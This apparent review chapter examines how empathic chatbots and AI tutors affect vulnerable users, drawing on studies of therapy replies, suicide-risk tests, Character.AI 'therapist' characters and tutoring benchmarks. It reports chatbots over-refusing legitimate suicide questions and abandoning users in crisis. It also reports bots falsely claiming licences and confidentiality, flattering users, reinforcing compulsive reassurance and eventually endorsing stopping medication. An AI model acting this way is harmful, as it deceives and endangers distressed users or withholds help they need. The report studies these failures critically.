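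Rare problems matter because so many people use these products. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. A random group of 60 users would usually include no one in this group. Small trials can therefore estimate the average benefit fairly but miss the people for whom a bad reply is most dangerous.

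### What therapists do differently

Recent chatbots can imitate much of a therapist's manner. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored chatbot sessions on the scale used for human therapists. The chatbots showed a lot of empathy but struggled to adapt cognitive behavioural therapy techniques to each user.

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, looked more closely at how the two groups' replies differ. They wrote two scenarios, each with five or six messages from an imaginary client. One client had a relationship problem involving both partners' parents, and the other had depression and social anxiety and eventually mentioned suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to every message, and the researchers collected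 replies from the May 2024 versions of popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Replika. Two raters then counted how often each therapist or chatbot showed certain behaviors.

| What the reply did | Therapists (average count) | Chatbots (average count) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught something about psychology | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something positive about the client | 0.8 | 2.3 |
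| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Expressed sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Named the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The differences in the first five rows were statistically significant, but those in sympathy and naming emotions were not. Therapists and chatbots were therefore about equally ready to recognise distress. They differed more in what they did next. The therapists asked questions, while the chatbots offered comfort and advice.

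Length explains some of this, since the chatbots wrote about 1,415 words on average and the therapists wrote 393. Per 1,000 words, the chatbots made about a third fewer suggestions than the therapists, but they still gave about twice as much reassurance and asked for detail only about a seventh as often. The lack of questions is the clearest difference, and a serious one, because a chatbot can't suit its reply to someone's circumstances if it hasn't asked about them.

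The design was somewhat artificial because the client's next message was the same whatever the therapist or chatbot had written, so good questions went unanswered. The chatbots are also more than two years old. But the 2026 research that Dolan describes found a similar weakness in tailoring treatment, which suggests that newer models still have the problem.

### When reassurance keeps anxiety going

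Reassurance is kind and, for most worries, harmless, but in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and some other anxiety problems it can become part of the illness. OCD involves unwanted, distressing thoughts and repeated acts that relieve the distress for a while, such as washing, checking a lock or asking somebody whether everything is all right.

Suppose Daniel, who has OCD, drives over a bump and worries that he has hit a cyclist. He asks a chatbot and feels much better when it replies that this sounds frightening, that he would almost certainly have noticed a collision, and that his concern shows how careful he is.

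Twenty minutes later, he remembers that the radio was on and worries that he missed the sound. The chatbot tells him he would also have felt the impact. He feels better again, but then wonders whether the bump was the impact. By midnight he has asked fifteen versions of the question, and each sympathetic answer has given him a new detail to doubt.

Each answer relieves Daniel's anxiety, which makes him more likely to ask again. He also never finds out whether his anxiety would have faded by itself, or whether he could have lived with not being certain. The next time he drives over a bump, he is likely to reach for his phone sooner.

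A standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, interrupts this pattern. The therapist helps the patient face the frightening thought without carrying out the act that relieves it, which for Daniel is asking whether he hit someone. A therapist might say that the doubt sounds painful, point out that he has asked several times already, and suggest he leave the question unanswered for ten minutes. This is still empathic, but it won't make him feel better as quickly as being told he hit nobody.

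A company that checks replies one at a time might approve all fifteen of the chatbot's answers, because each could be accurate and kind, and the problem is visible only in the repetition. A friend would probably notice the repetition, or at least get tired, but a chatbot will answer as often as Daniel asks. He may also give the comforting replies a thumbs-up, and if the company trains its models on such ratings, it rewards the wrong response.

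But it would be a mistake for chatbots to refuse everyone reassurance, because someone without OCD who asks once about a strange bump may just need an answer. A chatbot often won't have enough information to tell these users apart, and if Daniel starts a new conversation, it loses access to his earlier questions.

Daniel's case is a prediction based on how clinicians understand OCD. Scholich and colleagues did not test anyone with the condition, but their results suggest that a chatbot is more likely than a therapist to give him the reassurance he wants. Anvari and Wehbe, writing about therapy in general, argue that a therapist uses empathy partly to challenge distorted thinking, and that a chatbot that always agrees colludes with the user.

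### Mistaking warmth for treatment

Therapeutic misconception originally meant a research participant's mistaken belief that an experiment is meant to treat them personally. Writers on chatbots use the term for a user who overestimates the care a chatbot provides. Diel and colleagues explain that simulated empathy and validation can lead people to overestimate what a chatbot can do for them. Describing the product as "compassionate" may add to the confusion.

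Suppose a woman with worsening depression talks to a companion chatbot every evening. It remembers her medication, asks how she slept and tells her that they'll get through this together. She may reasonably feel that someone is following her case and postpone seeing a doctor. But no one has assessed her, no one will notice if she stops writing, and no one has a plan in case she gets worse. She can make this mistake even if she knows the chatbot is software, because the mistake is about what the service will do for her.

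Companies' marketing can encourage the misconception. *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025) examined Replika and the mental health chatbot Wysa. Wysa's makers called it a "clinically validated AI" but also said it couldn't help in a crisis or with severe problems. Replika's makers presented it as a companion "who cares" and included a crisis section in the app.

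Eight mental health workers then talked to both chatbots while playing the kind of client they usually see. They found the care generic and the replies potentially harmful, and rated their trust in the chatbots as low to medium. The group, which Moylan and Doherty recruited in 2023, was small and averaged less than two years' experience. Still, their reaction contrasts with the high alliance scores some users give. Good treatment could produce a high score, but so could a therapeutic misconception, and researchers can't tell which from the questionnaire alone.

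Zainab Iftikhar and other researchers at Brown University use the term "deceptive empathy" for wording that suggests an understanding the system doesn't have, such as "I hear you" or "Oh dear friend, I see you". They spent 18 months studying language models they had instructed to act as counsellors, and presented the results in October 2025. Trained peer counsellors held 110 sessions with the models, and licensed psychologists reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers identified 15 recurring kinds of ethical failure in five groups: deceptive empathy, poor understanding of context, weak collaboration, unfair discrimination and unsafe handling of crises.

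Some failures had little to do with deception. One model told a distressed user that other people don't define her self-worth. That reply sounds supportive and would suit many people, but it didn't address what was troubling her, which was guilt about disobeying the rules of her culture.

The study shows that these 15 kinds of failure occur, but not how often a typical user meets them. The researchers also didn't test human therapists in the same sessions. Human therapists say "I hear you" too, presumably without always feeling much. Iftikhar accepts that they can commit the same failures, but points out that professional boards can hold them to account, while no established system does this for chatbots. On this view, the phrase does most harm when it leads a user to expect care that nobody is responsible for providing.

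### Five therapists on Character.AI

Some chatbots go further and claim professional status. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for the consumer groups U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America, describes tests of four "therapist" characters and one "psychiatrist" on Character.AI. The company's rules forbid characters that give medical advice. One researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressant, and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

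All five characters said the conversations were confidential, although Character.AI's terms allow it to share user data with third parties. One falsely claimed to have a licence. Two eventually supported the user's wish to come off the medication and gave a plan for doing so.

One of these two, a therapist character, changed its advice gradually:

- At message 48, the user suggested stopping the medication. The character asked about side effects and whether the user had talked to their doctor.
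- About 15 messages later, it praised the user's "bravery" in wanting to stop.
- At message 68, it recommended a doctor's guidance again.
- Around message 97, it gave the user a plan for reducing the dose.
- Around message 115, after the user said that their psychiatrist considered the drug helpful, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

The psychiatrist character was more cautious at first. At message 56 it raised the dangers of stopping suddenly, and at about message 92 it was still steering the user towards their own psychiatrist. By about message 149, it was telling the user it was proud of them for wanting to stop.

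OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The feedback loop that reinforces delusions may also reinforce a user's grievance against a drug. After a user has sent dozens of messages about feeling numb and ignored, the model is more likely to sympathize again than to give a warning.

Five conversations by one researcher can't show how common this is. The researcher also kept returning to the subject of stopping the drug, though a real patient who dislikes a medication might do the same. A brief check isn't enough, since a reviewer who had stopped at message 56 would have found both characters fairly responsible.

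### Missed danger and abrupt withdrawal

A chatbot can fail a suicidal user by missing the danger and continuing the conversation as normal, which leaves the user without help. It can also detect the danger but end the conversation, which may feel like a rejection just when the user has finally told someone.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies from 2021 to 2025. In the largest experiment, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies. Experts had sorted the questions by how risky they would be to answer.

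ChatGPT and Claude appropriately answered all the questions with very low risk, and all three chatbots appropriately declined to answer those with very high risk. For questions between these levels, the degree of risk had little effect on whether the chatbots answered. ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions whose answers could help a person attempt suicide.

Gemini's odds of giving a direct answer were about a tenth of ChatGPT's. Such caution prevents some dangerous answers, but it can also deny help to a worried parent or a student writing an essay. A company can't solve the problem just by making its chatbot refuse more often, because the chatbot still has to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

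A student who writes at one in the morning that nobody cares also falls between ordinary distress and a clear emergency. The message mentions no plan and no wish to die, so a simple search for alarming words would not flag it. The chatbot would have to ask follow-up questions, and the chatbots in the comparison with therapists asked too few.

Commercial mental health chatbots have also responded poorly to more obvious signs of danger. Another study in the review tested 29 of them with messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and none met the researchers' criteria for an adequate response. Shankar and colleagues describe a study in which 88% of chatbots resumed the conversation after shutting down because a user was becoming more suicidal. These shutdowns provide little protection because the user can undo them by typing another message.

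The evidence about abrupt withdrawal is more limited, but it comes from more than one study. Shankar and colleagues report research in which guardrails harmed users by cutting off therapeutic conversations at critical moments. In the Brown study, several models disengaged or ended the session when a user mentioned suicidal thoughts, without giving a helpline number. Clinicians call this abandonment. A therapist who thinks a client is in danger stays with them while arranging other help.

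Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Elbarbary and colleagues note that predictions of suicidal behaviour from traditional risk factors have been only slightly better than chance, so a chatbot that rates a case differently from a clinician may not always be wrong. The difficulty of prediction matters less for how a chatbot responds, because asking about safety and offering a route to human help are sensible even when nobody can predict what the person will do.

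Some chatbots have helped suicidal people. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% (about 30 people) said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts, though the survey can't show what would have happened without the app. In hospital emergency departments, a purpose-built chatbot significantly improved the delivery of evidence-based care.

Elbarbary and colleagues also describe a version of GPT-4 that researchers adapted to follow an established method of crisis intervention. It scored highly on all six of the researchers' measures, but these included the interface and user satisfaction as well as safety. Elbarbary and colleagues conclude that clinical design matters more than the underlying technology. The evidence suggests they are right, though no study in their review compared a specialised chatbot with a general-purpose one on the same suicidal users.

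All of these crisis tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The 9,000 replies came from GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now very old. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which responses to suicidal messages improved over time, although gaps remained at higher levels of risk, so current models may well do better. A new test would need to include long conversations as well as single questions. The Character.AI psychiatrist gave good advice for about 90 messages, and a person in crisis may talk for much longer than that before mentioning suicide.

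## AI tutors and young users

A tutor has to respond when a pupil types "I hate this" over a maths problem, even though the pupil is rarely in the kind of danger that crisis tests are designed to detect. Frustrated pupils may give up, bored ones may skim the hints, and confused ones may either think harder or stop altogether. A few kind words may keep the pupil working. The risk is that the tutor comforts the pupil by removing the difficulty that the exercise was meant to make them work through.

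### Feelings during a lesson

Students often become confused or frustrated even with a patient tutor. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2025) analysed two semesters of conversations between 261 American undergraduates and PyTutor, an AI programming tutor that gives hints but not complete solutions. Students showed confusion in 22% of their messages, curiosity in 16%, frustration in 9% and anxiety in fewer than 1%. The more negative messages were followed by another negative message 49% of the time and by a positive one 29% of the time.

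Three AI models assigned these labels and no person checked them, which is a problem because a calm student and a miserable one can both write "I don't get it". It is also impossible to tell from the logs whether anything PyTutor wrote helped students recover.

A British classroom trial gives a clearer example of why a tutor needs to notice a pupil's mood. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, and could override its messages. Pupils did about 5.5 percentage points better on a new topic after these sessions than after ordinary human tutoring, although the plausible range (−1.4 to +12.4) includes no difference. But the tutors reported that LearnLM sometimes kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One said that pupils got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question",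 so the tutor had to step in.

There is also evidence that encouragement helps, though most of it isn't about AI. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites research in which teachers supported students' motivation by acknowledging their point of view and expressing confidence in them. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial of AI feedback in which 459 Grade 10 pupils wrote and then revised essays in English. Those who got the feedback improved their essays slightly more than those who got only a general instruction to revise (effect size 0.19). They also reported more motivation for future writing tasks (0.36) and more positive emotions (0.34). The trial shows that specific feedback is better than almost none, but it doesn't show that warm wording caused these gains.

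AI tutors can sound encouraging. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 people with teaching experience to compare human and AI tutors in 210 pairs of maths dialogues, without telling them that any of the tutors were AI. On empathy, 80% of them preferred the AI tutor more often than the human one. But the pupils in both sets of dialogues were simulated, and the raters saw only the first five turns. The human tutors may also have shown less empathy because a language model was playing the pupil. The researchers did not measure whether the more empathetic tutors taught more effectively.

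### How comfort can replace the work

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) illustrates bad tutoring with a pupil who asks whether x = 2 solves the equation 3x + 5 = 20. A pupil in this position might also write, "I'm so stupid at this."

A good tutor might reply that many people find these equations hard, and ask what 3x + 5 equals when x is 2. The pupil gets 11, sees that this is too small and tries a bigger number. The tutor has acknowledged the pupil's feeling in half a sentence and left the maths to the pupil.

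A tutor that comforts too readily might write, "You're not stupid at all! It's x = 5," and then show the working. The reply is correct and probably makes the pupil feel better, but the pupil has done no algebra and may have learned that sounding upset is a quick way to get the answer.

Praise can also mislead. If the tutor replies, "Great thinking, you're so close!", the pupil still doesn't know what went wrong and may think 2 was nearly right. Praising something the pupil did well, such as trying out a number, would be more useful.

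Dependence on approval takes longer to develop. Suppose the pupil solves an equation, gets x = 5 and asks if that's right, and the tutor replies, "Yes! I'm so proud of you!" The pupil could have checked by putting 5 back into the equation. After twenty exchanges like this, the pupil may wait for praise instead of checking, which won't work in an exam.

Sycophancy makes these problems worse. *Check My Work?* (2025) reports that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, was up to 15% more accurate when a student mentioned the right answer, and less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. More capable models showed smaller effects. A student who already understands the topic therefore gets better help than one who doesn't. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) adds that students may defer to AI feedback without realising how much it depends on what they said first.

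In the Oxford experiment, warm models made the most errors when users were both sad and mistaken, like this pupil. The experiment did not test tutors, and a tutor given the correct solution might do better.

### What SafeTutors measures

SafeTutors is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for AI tutors in maths, physics and chemistry. It sorts the ways a tutor can fail into eleven categories:

| Risk category | Example of what the tutor does wrong |
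|---|---|
| Cognitive | Does the pupil's thinking for them |
| Epistemic | States rules without giving reasons or sources |
| Metacognitive | Marks the work before the pupil has tried to check it |
| Motivational and affective | Ignores effort and confusion, or makes the task too easy |
| Developmental and equity | Pitches help at the wrong level or assumes a particular culture |
| Instructional alignment | Drifts away from what the lesson is meant to teach |
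| Behavioural and inquiry | Helps the pupil avoid the work |
| Ethical and epistemic integrity | Produces work that the pupil can pass off as their own |
| Informational and semantic | Teaches something false |
| Reflective and critical | Presents one answer as settled and leaves no room for doubt |
| Pedagogical relationship | Encourages blind trust, dependence or emotional attachment |

The motivational category of failures also includes a flat, impersonal style that ignores the pupil's effort, so making a tutor less warm could fix one problem and cause another.

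Hazra and colleagues tested ten open models and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. Three AI judges voted on whether each tutor had shown the risk being tested. According to the paper's abstract, the rate of pedagogical failures rose from 17.7% on single questions to 77.8% in conversations.

Those figures cover only the pedagogical relationship category. Across all eleven categories, the average failure rate rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. Most categories already had high rates on single questions, and factual errors became much less common in conversations. For GPT-5-mini, the relationship failure rate rose from 9–22% on single questions to 88–93% in conversations.

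The researchers made the conversations deliberately difficult by adapting a method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules, in which the user starts with a reasonable request and gradually asks for more. In one example, the pupil begins by asking for an explanation of a problem about the price of socks and ends by insisting that the tutor solve it. Real pupils sometimes behave like this, but not in every conversation.

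Longer conversations also give a tutor more chances to fail. If a tutor had a 17.7% chance of failing at each turn, and the turns were independent, it would fail at least once in 62% of five-turn conversations (1 − 0.823^5) and 79% of eight-turn ones (1 − 0.823^8). The rise to 77.8% therefore doesn't prove that tutors behave worse as conversations go on. The rise still matters to pupils, because homework help usually takes more than one message.

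SafeTutors gives even less information about emotional attachment. Its relationship category combines attachment with excessive trust and loss of independence, without giving a separate rate for each. In the published example for this category, the pupil demands an answer rather than affection. The 77.8% figure may mostly reflect tutors doing the work for pupils.

One of the three AI judges, DeepSeek-32B, also rated whether pupils' understanding improved, and rarely detected any improvement. But the researchers had written the pupils' messages in advance, so even an excellent tutor would have had trouble producing any.

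### Which style adolescents prefer

The best direct evidence on how young people respond to a caring style comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025). The study showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, two conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project.

In one conversation, the chatbot used a relational style, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it used a transparent style and talked about what "many students" experience. Each conversation was about 175 words long, and the researchers randomised the order.

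Among those who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 66.8% of adolescents chose the relational chatbot, compared with 53.4% of parents choosing for their child. Fewer chose the transparent one (13.8% of adolescents and 28.8% of parents). The share of adolescents who chose the relational chatbot falls to about 60% if the 31 who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure are included.

The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

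| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |

The researchers found significant differences in every rating except helpfulness, and concluded that adolescents saw the two styles as similarly helpful. But a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality, and the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. The result therefore doesn't show that designers can make a chatbot less intimate without making it less useful.

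The researchers adjusted their test for background characteristics such as age and gender. In a plain comparison of the published averages and standard deviations, the helpfulness gap would be significant, with a t value of at least 3.2 (the usual threshold is about 2). A transparent style may therefore make a chatbot seem somewhat less helpful to adolescents.

### Why the preference is hard to interpret

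The student's lines differed between the two conversations, as did the chatbot's style. In the relational one, the student says that being ignored "made me feel like I wasn't important" and later thanks the chatbot. In the transparent one, the student worries about seeming annoying and never thanks it. Some readers may have responded to the student's lines as much as to the chatbot's.

The transparent style also combined a reminder about AI with rather impersonal advice, so the experiment can't show whether the honesty or the textbook tone put adolescents off. A chatbot could admit to having no feelings and still ask the student what happened.

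The comparison with parents is also flawed because the two groups saw different labels. Adolescents chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", but the parents' options also had labels describing a friendly "best-friend" chatbot and an honest "helper" chatbot. Some parents may have chosen the helper because of the word "honest".

Kim and colleagues also compared the adolescents' relationships and moods, using scales on which 50 is average and 10 points is one standard deviation. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 vs. 51.9), more stress (55.8 vs. 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 vs. 44.9). They also had poorer friendships than adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Depression did not differ significantly between the groups.

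These differences are large enough to take seriously, but the adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were mostly close to average and not in crisis. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent one, so that group's averages are uncertain. More than half of the sample had used a companion app, so the results can't show whether lonely or anxious adolescents are drawn to warm chatbots or whether using such chatbots had already affected them.

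Above all, the participants only read the conversations rather than taking part in them. Finding a chatbot's words appealing for a few minutes is different from coming to rely on it, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure reliance. Neither chatbot was tutoring, and a pupil might enjoy a chatbot's affection after a bad day but find it irritating while solving an equation.

### The missing evidence on attachment to tutors

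There is no good evidence on how often pupils become emotionally attached to AI tutors. Experiments with adults have found that a relationship-seeking chatbot increases attachment, but those participants talked about personal matters or politics. Focusing on schoolwork might keep a pupil's relationship with a tutor more businesslike, or years of daily use might strengthen the attachment.

Researchers more often study students' reliance on AI tutors for answers than their affection for them. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), 12 university students said that an AI maths tutor had made them more engaged, while five worried about relying on it too much. One of the five said that because the tutor made information so easy to find, they spent less time working out how to start a problem. This could harm learning even if the student feels no affection for the tutor.

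Some students may be more reserved with an AI tutor than with a human one. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, students had two sessions with the same human tutor but believed that one was with an AI. Some said they had chatted more casually with the "human" and been more direct and transactional with the "AI". If pupils do the same with a real AI tutor, it may have fewer signs of how they feel.

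In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated a class of 20 students who chatted, quarrelled and sometimes took their troubles to an AI counsellor with one of six response styles. In all ten versions of the classroom, a counsellor that always affirmed the students left them less self-reliant and more dependent on AI after 50 days than having no AI. A counsellor that calmly proposed solutions made no consistent difference.

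The simulation's rules partly produced this result. Whenever a stressed student didn't consult the AI, the program increased the student's self-reliance, even if the student told nobody about the problem. A second AI decided how much each consultation changed the student. Tamai and Dan say their results do not measure effects on people, but the results do suggest the hypothesis that practical help creates less dependence than constant affirmation.

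Researchers could test how an AI tutor's warmth affects pupils by randomly assigning classes to a warm or a plain version of the same tutor for a school year. They would need to measure how well pupils work without the tutor, how often they ask a teacher or classmate for help, and how they feel when they lose access to it.

### Confiding in AI at school

Pupils don't always keep homework and personal problems separate. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of Americans aged 9 to 17 would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before asking a trusted adult. A pupil who is already asking a chatbot about chemistry can easily mention an argument with a friend.

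KUNR's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) reports on a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, in which 42% of students said that they or someone they knew had used AI for companionship. This wording can make a rare behaviour look common. If only one student in 100 did this, and each student knew the habits of 50 others, about 40% could truthfully say yes. The true share is probably well above 1%, but this question doesn't measure it.

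CDT also found that students who reported more uses of AI at their school were more likely to know someone who considered AI a friend or romantic partner, according to Newser's *High-School Kids Are Dating AI Now*. School use might encourage emotional use, or students interested in AI may notice more of both. Many students said they had confided in AI on school-issued devices, without realising that the school might be able to track what they wrote. Students could therefore unknowingly reveal self-harm to their school, even if they would never tell a teacher about it.

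Teachers have also noticed pupils confiding in AI. EMARKETER's *AI chatbots are becoming a go-to support tool for students* reports that 45% of school leaders surveyed had seen students become emotionally attached to chatbots or AI companions. The survey came from Linewize, which sells digital safety products to schools. It recorded staff impressions and did not single out AI tutors.

AI may affect classroom relationships even if nobody confides in it. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, half of students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, describes classes in which pupils directed questions to AI instead of classmates and quiet pupils asked the teacher even less than before. A shy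 pupil may find an AI tutor's patience a relief and so get less practice at speaking up.

### Wellbeing chatbots in schools

Some schools provide chatbots specifically for personal problems. One of these, Alongside, lets students send a school counsellor a summary of their chat and goals. EdSurge's *Students' AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors* (2025) reports that 41% of students did so in the 2024–25 school year. This is encouraging, given that most young people in RAND's survey who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody. But the figure comes from Alongside itself, and some of those students might have gone to a counsellor anyway. The figure also doesn't show whether the students who most needed help were among the 59% who didn't share.

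A chatbot without a good way to connect users to human help could do serious harm. Saha and colleagues cite tests in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately to simulated teenage crises nearly 80% of the time and directed the user to relevant support only 10% of the time. A school product may do better than a companion app, but the review found that researchers had evaluated few of the safeguards proposed for young people.

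Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes a resolution by the Alberta Teachers' Association in Canada against AI that simulates friendship, counselling or intimate relationships in classrooms or student support. The association's Phil McRae points out that schools require police checks even for volunteers, and that a teacher who breaches professional standards can lose the right to teach. He asks who would be responsible if an AI system committed a similar breach.

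McRae also worries that schools without enough counsellors will use chatbots as a cheap substitute. His argument is strongest where a school could realistically hire a counsellor. Where it can't, a pupil may have to choose between an imperfect chatbot and waiting for help. A ban on counselling chatbots doesn't shorten that wait. The resolution is not legally binding, and it doesn't oppose AI in general. Eight in ten Alberta teachers use AI regularly.

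### Learners with disabilities

An AI tutor could be especially useful to a pupil who needs an explanation ten times or takes a long time to type a reply. The same pupil may spend more time with it than classmates do. A tutor that gives away answers would then do more damage, and a pupil who takes language literally might believe a tutor that says it is proud of them. These are reasonable guesses, but there is very little evidence for or against them.

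*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) reports a British survey by the charity Internet Matters in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among "vulnerable" children, the share was 50%. That group included both pupils with special educational needs and children with a physical or mental health condition that required professional help, so the survey can't show whether the difference applies to autistic pupils, dyslexic pupils or neither.

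The larger studies don't fill this gap. Only 15 of the 284 adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment had an autism diagnosis, too few for a reliable comparison. SafeTutors tests whether a tutor gives help at the right level, but Hazra and colleagues give no separate results for pupils with disabilities.

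## Detecting vulnerability by group or by situation

A company that wrote its safety rules for a group as broad as the "vulnerable" children in the Internet Matters survey would be guessing what most of those children need.

To protect vulnerable users, companies can set the same limits for everyone, write stricter rules for groups such as minors or psychiatric patients, or respond to signs of trouble in the conversation. Xu and colleagues argue for responding to signs of trouble, with group membership as a supporting clue.

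### Problems with uniform limits and group rules

Uniform limits are easy to run and don't require the company to guess anything about its users. Xu and colleagues object that a single forbidden phrase rarely causes the harm. They argue that "I understand, and I am here" and "That sounds difficult; here are some options" can be equally harmful if the chatbot offers either without limit. Banning warm language would also take support away from isolated users who benefit from it.

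This is a good argument against banning warmth or whole subjects, but a weaker one against narrow limits. For example, no user needs a chatbot that makes them feel guilty for going to bed, so a company can forbid that for everyone without identifying the vulnerable users.

Group rules come from child protection law and medical research ethics. Anthropic applies a blunt one by restricting its consumer services to adults. Xu and colleagues argue that a list of vulnerable groups can never be complete, because carers, refugees and bereaved people have as good a case for inclusion as minors and psychiatric patients. The groups also overlap, as in their example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the rules for older, ill and isolated people conflict, a system might apply the strictest one, which restricts people more the more troubles they have,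 or the first one that matches, which is arbitrary.

Group membership also changes too slowly to track vulnerability that comes and goes, for example after a divorce or diagnosis. The label itself can do harm, because calling people fragile gives others an excuse to override what they say they need.

People outside the listed groups get no extra protection. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former policy analyst who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A rule for minors would not have covered her, though one case can't show that better detection would have saved her.

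### Four elements and five situations

Xu and colleagues define a vulnerability situation by four elements:

- The user's condition, including their mood, health, circumstances and history with the chatbot.
- The content of the conversation, such as a mention of self-harm or a request for approval.
- The pattern developing between the user and the chatbot, such as growing exclusivity.
- The setting, including product features such as memory and whether any person oversees the conversation.

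The danger comes from the combination of who the user is and how they are using the AI. A grieving man who asks a chatbot for a recipe is probably in little danger, but the same man may be at risk if he talks all night to an AI companion that remembers his wife's name.

The framework has five types of situation, which can overlap:

| Situation | What is at stake | How a warm reply can do harm | Possible sign |
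|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily safety | Soothes a user who should be getting help | Mentioning an injury or overdose |
| Emotional | Coping with feelings | Intensifies distress or feeds a need for reassurance | Asking for comfort repeatedly |
| Cognitive | Sound beliefs | Seems to confirm a false belief | Asking the chatbot to confirm a suspicion |
| Autonomy | Making one's own decisions | Steers or replaces the user's judgement | Handing over an important choice |
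| Relational | Ties with other people | Becomes the user's main outlet | Distress when the chatbot is unavailable |

Daniel's fifteen questions about the bump in the road would count as an emotional situation, and Allan Brooks's supposed discoveries as a cognitive one. When several situations occur together, the most urgent takes priority. The system can identify these situations without diagnosing anyone. For example, it can detect that agreeing with a story of persecution would be unsafe without determining whether the user has psychosis.

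The physical type also includes people with long-term conditions such as chronic pain. Xu and colleagues warn against treating every conversation with these people as an emergency.

### Why age still matters

Xu and colleagues still use group membership to identify vulnerable users, above all minors. They worry more about thousands of ordinary conversations than about one bad one, because the ordinary ones may teach a child what to expect from a relationship before the child can question it. This effect would not be visible in any single message, so age is the only available clue.

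They therefore treat age as a "prior", a starting assumption that justifies more caution before any sign of vulnerability appears. Age can also give a sign more weight once it appears. But age should not be a "gate" that alone decides who gets protection. They use groups to decide where to look and the situation to decide what to do.

The distinction between groups and situations is less sharp than it sounds. If a risk leaves no trace in the conversation, the only way to reduce it is to protect every minor in every conversation, which is a group rule. The framework keeps some rules for minors and adds responses to situations. That seems sensible, but it departs less from current policy than the criticism of group rules suggests.

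### A bereaved fifteen-year-old

Xu and colleagues give the example of a bereaved adolescent in an isolated household, who may be in emotional, relational and autonomy situations at once. Suppose Maya is 15, her father died in the spring, and her mother works nights. She talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. One night she writes, "You're the only one who gets it. Mum wants us to move in with my aunt. Just tell me what to do."

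Maya's case has all four elements. She is grieving, she is asking the chatbot to make a family decision, she has started to treat it as her only confidant, and the app stores everything while no adult sees the conversation.

A uniform ban on discussing death would leave a bereaved 15-year-old alone with her grief. A rule for minors would limit the chatbot's affection if the company knew her age, but it would treat her like everyone else her age. It would do nothing if she had registered as 19. A system that responded to the situation would become more careful about exclusivity and about giving her a decision that night. It could be less cautious in the autumn if she was seeing her friends. If she wrote that she had taken pills, it would put her physical safety before everything else.

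Maya's case also exposes a problem in the framework. Xu and colleagues write that attachment becomes visible only across many conversations, yet they also want each assessment to expire with the situation so that it doesn't become a permanent label. A system can detect that Maya has stopped mentioning her friends only if it keeps some record of what she used to say. A company could store her conversations without any judgement about her, but those conversations describe her grief in detail and so reveal more than a label would.

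### How companies estimate age

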